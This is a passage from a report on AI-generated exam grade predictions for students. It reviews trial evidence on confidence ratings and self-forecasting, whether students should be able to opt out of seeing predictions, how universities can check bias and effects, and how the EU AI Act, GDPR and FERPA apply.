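The differences weren't statistically significant. The textbook links couldn't help students who didn't click on them, and only about 28% clicked before the first midterm, rising to 39% before the third. Among students who had started in the bottom fifth, links and comments together seemed to raise scores by about five percentage points, but this result wasn't significant either (p = 0.067). A link under a predicted grade might do no better, although a student worried about failing may have more reason to click.

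All four versions in Ahmad and colleagues' trial required confidence ratings and written explanations, so the trial can't establish their conclusion that these two features had the greatest effect. The evidence comes from 279 survey responses after the first midterm and interviews with 19 students.

In the survey, 82% of students reported more confidence about topics they had practised, and 73% reported remembering and applying specific ideas from the practice during the exam. Any good practice exam might produce similar answers. Students could also have become more confident without judging their knowledge more accurately. The researchers had students' confidence ratings and results over three exams, but they don't report whether the ratings became more accurate. They found that more confident students scored about six percentage points higher. This suggests that students had some idea of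 what they knew, but not that rating their confidence taught them anything.

The interviews better illustrate how the ratings might work. One student would feel fairly sure of an answer, then realise while writing the explanation that "I don't actually have a reason to think that". Students read the feedback most carefully when it surprised them, especially when they had been sure of a wrong answer. Someone who has recorded an estimate can't easily pretend afterwards to have known the result all along.

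The requirement also had drawbacks. Some students wrote filler, and others chose the middle of the confidence scale almost every time. A student with ADHD found it exhausting to explain every answer. Still, 760 students used the system before the second midterm, when they got no course credit for doing so, which suggests that most found the extra work bearable.

A dashboard could borrow the idea by asking students for their own forecast before showing the model's. This should reduce anchoring, at least in the first estimate, and it would record how surprising the prediction was. After the exam, students could compare both forecasts with the result. If a student had forecast 75, the model had predicted 60 and the result was 66, the student was off by nine points and the model by six. One result is little evidence, but over several courses the student might learn how much weight to give each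 forecast.

The evidence for having students forecast their own scores before they see the AI's prediction is promising but limited. Training in self-prediction helped overconfident students slightly in Lee, Stinar and colleagues' trial, but Morphew's emails didn't help the weakest students. The practice-exam trial didn't compare students who forecast first with students who saw the same prediction without forecasting, so a university would need to make that comparison.

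### Letting students calculate their own forecast

Armstrong's students went further and produced the model's prediction themselves by typing their marks into the spreadsheet, which became available about three and a half weeks before the exam. They could see exactly which marks the formula used and how it used them. The tool was also anonymous, so a low prediction couldn't affect a teacher's expectations.

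Of the 282 students who answered a survey two weeks later, 144 had tried the forecast. It was noticeably lower than expected for 29% of these users and higher for only 6%, which fits the usual pattern of overconfidence. About 47% reported studying more than they had intended, and 3% reported studying less. The forecast made 35% of users more worried and 31% of them more relaxed or confident, while 74% recommended offering it again.

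These answers look encouraging, but Armstrong had no control group, and students often decide to study more as an exam approaches, even without a forecast. The survey measured what students reported doing, and because it was anonymous, Armstrong couldn't connect their answers to their exam results.

In Armstrong's analysis, the gap between the forecast and what students expected had no direct link with extra studying, contrary to what the earlier worked example assumed. Students reported studying more if their forecast was low, whether or not it surprised them, and also if it had worried them. Armstrong suggests that students may be satisfied with a range of grades. Someone who expects 75 but would accept anything above 70 may be disappointed by a forecast of 71 and still not change their plans. The survey was a crude test, though, since students reported only whether the forecast was higher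 than, lower than or close to their expectations, and had to remember those expectations after seeing the forecast.

The spreadsheet's main weakness was that it reached few of the students who had most to gain.

| Forecast grade | Students in the course | Reported using the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 57 | 30 (53%) |
| 70 to 79 | 153 | 67 (44%) |
| 60 to 69 | 168 | 41 (24%) |
| Below 60 | 87 | 6 (7%) |

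Armstrong handed out the survey in class, where weak students were more likely to be absent, so the real gap in use may be smaller, though it is probably still considerable. An optional tool suits students who already keep track of their marks, and they are likely to learn the least from predictions.

### Letting students choose not to see a prediction

Among the 138 students who hadn't tried the spreadsheet, 51 could already estimate their grade, and only 11, about 4% of everyone surveyed, preferred not to know. The others weren't interested or had some other reason. At Ulster, almost all the postgraduates declined to look at their forecasts, so the share of students who avoid a forecast varies with the setting.

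Letting students choose whether to see their predicted score protects those who expect it to make them anxious, and is easy to do. But those who opt out may include overconfident students whom an accurate prediction would have helped. A university can reduce this problem by offering tutoring to every student the model flags, whether or not they ask to see the prediction.

Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, takes a similar position in its code of practice for learning analytics. A university may withhold a result it thinks would harm a student's progress or wellbeing, provided it has a clear policy for doing so, but it must let students see the result if they ask. This seems a reasonable compromise, although students can only ask for a prediction if they know it exists.

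### What institutions can check

Universities usually ask how accurate a prediction system is before buying it. They should also ask how seeing the predictions affects students, because accurate predictions can still discourage them. Armstrong cites a 1971 experiment in which Beyer gave new university students forecasts of their first-semester grade averages. Beyer deliberately made half of the forecasts too high, which had no significant effect on the students' grades. No known experiment has randomly varied exam predictions, and Beyer's is the closest to it, though it concerned grade averages and misled students.

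A university can test the effect of predicted scores more honestly by withholding genuine predictions from some students. Suppose 10,000 students are due to get a dashboard, and the university removes the predicted score for a random 1,000 of them. It would then have about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, or 1.4 points if exam marks have a standard deviation of 15. Those 1,000 students would not lose a proven benefit, since no one yet knows whether the prediction helps. The university should decide in advance which groups to compare, so that it doesn't pick out a subgroup afterwards because its result is striking.

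The university should also check the error rates for different groups of students, such as those with disabilities or from particular ethnic backgrounds. This is difficult when a group is small. If 40 disabled students pass and the model had wrongly flagged six of them, the false-alarm rate is 15%, but the true rate could be from about 7% to 29%. If the rate among other students were 10%, the university couldn't tell whether the model was worse for disabled students. It would have to combine several years of results, or share results with other universities that use the same system.

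Staff training is often recommended, but little direct evidence supports it. UNESCO's 2024 framework of AI skills for teachers covers ethics and human control as well as technical basics, but a list of skills doesn't show that training makes anyone better at judging a prediction. Georgia State's advising programme included much more than training, so it can't show whether training itself has that effect.

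Practice with real cases would probably teach advisers more than a lecture about bias. A university could give them the records of 20 former students, ask them to forecast each result, then show them the model's prediction and the actual result. They would see where the model is weak and how often their own judgement is better. This method has some support from Li and colleagues' experiment, in which feedback after every question helped people resist the influence of an AI's confidence.

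Finally, someone has to act on the warnings. A university can avoid the gap in Wisconsin's records by assigning each flagged student to a named member of staff, who records when they contacted the student, what help they offered and whether the student accepted it.

The number of flags also has to fit the time staff have for meetings. The invented course of 1,000 students produced 205 flags. Half-hour meetings with all 205 students would take more than 100 hours. If staff have only 50 hours, the university must decide in advance whom to see first. The Milan pilot suggests that the students with the highest predicted risk aren't necessarily the best ones to start with.

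### Which predictions are high-risk under EU law

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems intended to decide on admission or assign people to institutions and courses, evaluate what people have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating during tests. Predicting a grade isn't on the list as such, so whether a prediction system is high-risk depends on how the prediction is intended to be used.

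The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret these categories. In the category for evaluating learning, the Commission includes only systems that contribute to a final grade, a qualification or a similar decision. It excludes systems that give feedback during a course, including learning analytics platforms that track progress and inform teachers. It also excludes apps that learners choose for themselves, unless they lead to an officially recognised qualification.

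None of the Commission's education examples is a predicted grade, but its reasoning suggests the following answers.

| Use of the same predicted score | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| A learner sees it in an app they chose to use | No |
| A university shows it only to the student, as feedback | No |
| A teacher sees it and offers extra help | No |
| A teacher takes it into account when deciding a final grade | Yes |
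| A school uses it to place a pupil in a lower-level course | Yes |
| A university uses it to decide on admission | Yes |

It can be hard to tell whether a system is high-risk. In the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* examples, a learning assistant that reports on a student's progress becomes high-risk if the teacher also uses the reports to decide grades. A dashboard could become high-risk in the same way, without any change to the software. The draft guidelines mention recommending remedial lessons as one purpose of evaluating students, yet they exempt software that adapts lessons to a student's performance. The exemption probably covers a suggestion to revise fractions, but not a prediction that sends a pupil to a compulsory remedial class.

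The Act exempts some systems on its list of high-risk uses if they do only minor work, such as sorting application files. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes analysing personal data to predict how someone will perform. A university that uses individual predictions to place students therefore can't avoid the rules by calling the predictions preparatory. But profiling doesn't make a system high-risk if its intended use isn't on the list.

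A score shown only to the learner will usually fall outside the high-risk rules, because the high-risk list covers decisions that institutions make about people. A displayed prediction may instead do harm through the student's own reaction, as when a student decides to drop a course after seeing a low score that may be wrong. Lawmakers have a reasonable case for leaving such displays out, since the evidence of harm is uncertain and strict rules would burden many harmless study apps. But this leaves students dependent mainly on designers and universities for protection.

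### Human oversight and the new deadlines

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Under Article 26, a school or university that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

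These duties would give many schools the named person that Wisconsin's system lacked, but they don't guarantee good judgement, as the Greek teachers' reviews of wrong marks showed. The Act also doesn't require teachers to record their own forecast before they see the model's, which would make the review stronger.

The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses, including education. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market, so an older prediction system may be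 exempt for longer.

Since February 2025, schools and universities have been banned from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. They may still use a dashboard to predict that a student will fail, but not to detect discouragement from the student's face.

The 2026 amendment also weakened a duty on organisations that use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of it, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The European Union says it made the change because of the burden on smaller organisations. A university might satisfy the new wording with a single optional workshop, which would do little for advisers who never attend.

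The other change makes it easier to check for bias. Data on ethnicity, health and disability has special legal protection, and the original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use it for finding and correcting bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. A university could use this data to check whether an early-warning system not classed as high-risk wrongly flags disabled students more often than other students. It may do so only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards, and the permission doesn't oblige anyone to check.

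### Data protection and student records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to predictions about identifiable students. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents, but even under an exception, the person must normally be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene.

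Showing a student a predicted score isn't usually a decision of this kind, but automatically refusing the student a place on a course because of the score probably is. Decisions that a human formally makes but that closely follow the model's prediction fall between these cases. In 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The case concerned lending, but a university that nearly always follows its model when placing students might face the same argument, even if an adviser signs off each placement.

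In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records and to ask the school to correct any that are inaccurate or misleading. The law covers schools that receive federal education funding, and these rights pass to students when they turn 18 or start college. A stored risk score would normally count as an education record, because it is about an identifiable student and is kept by the school or a company acting for it.

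This right is of limited use for challenging a prediction. A student can point out that the school recorded an absence wrongly, but it is much harder to show that a 60% chance of graduating is inaccurate. The law also doesn't require a school to explain how the model works or to tell each student about a new score. Some students in Wisconsin didn't know their scores existed, so they could hardly ask to see them.
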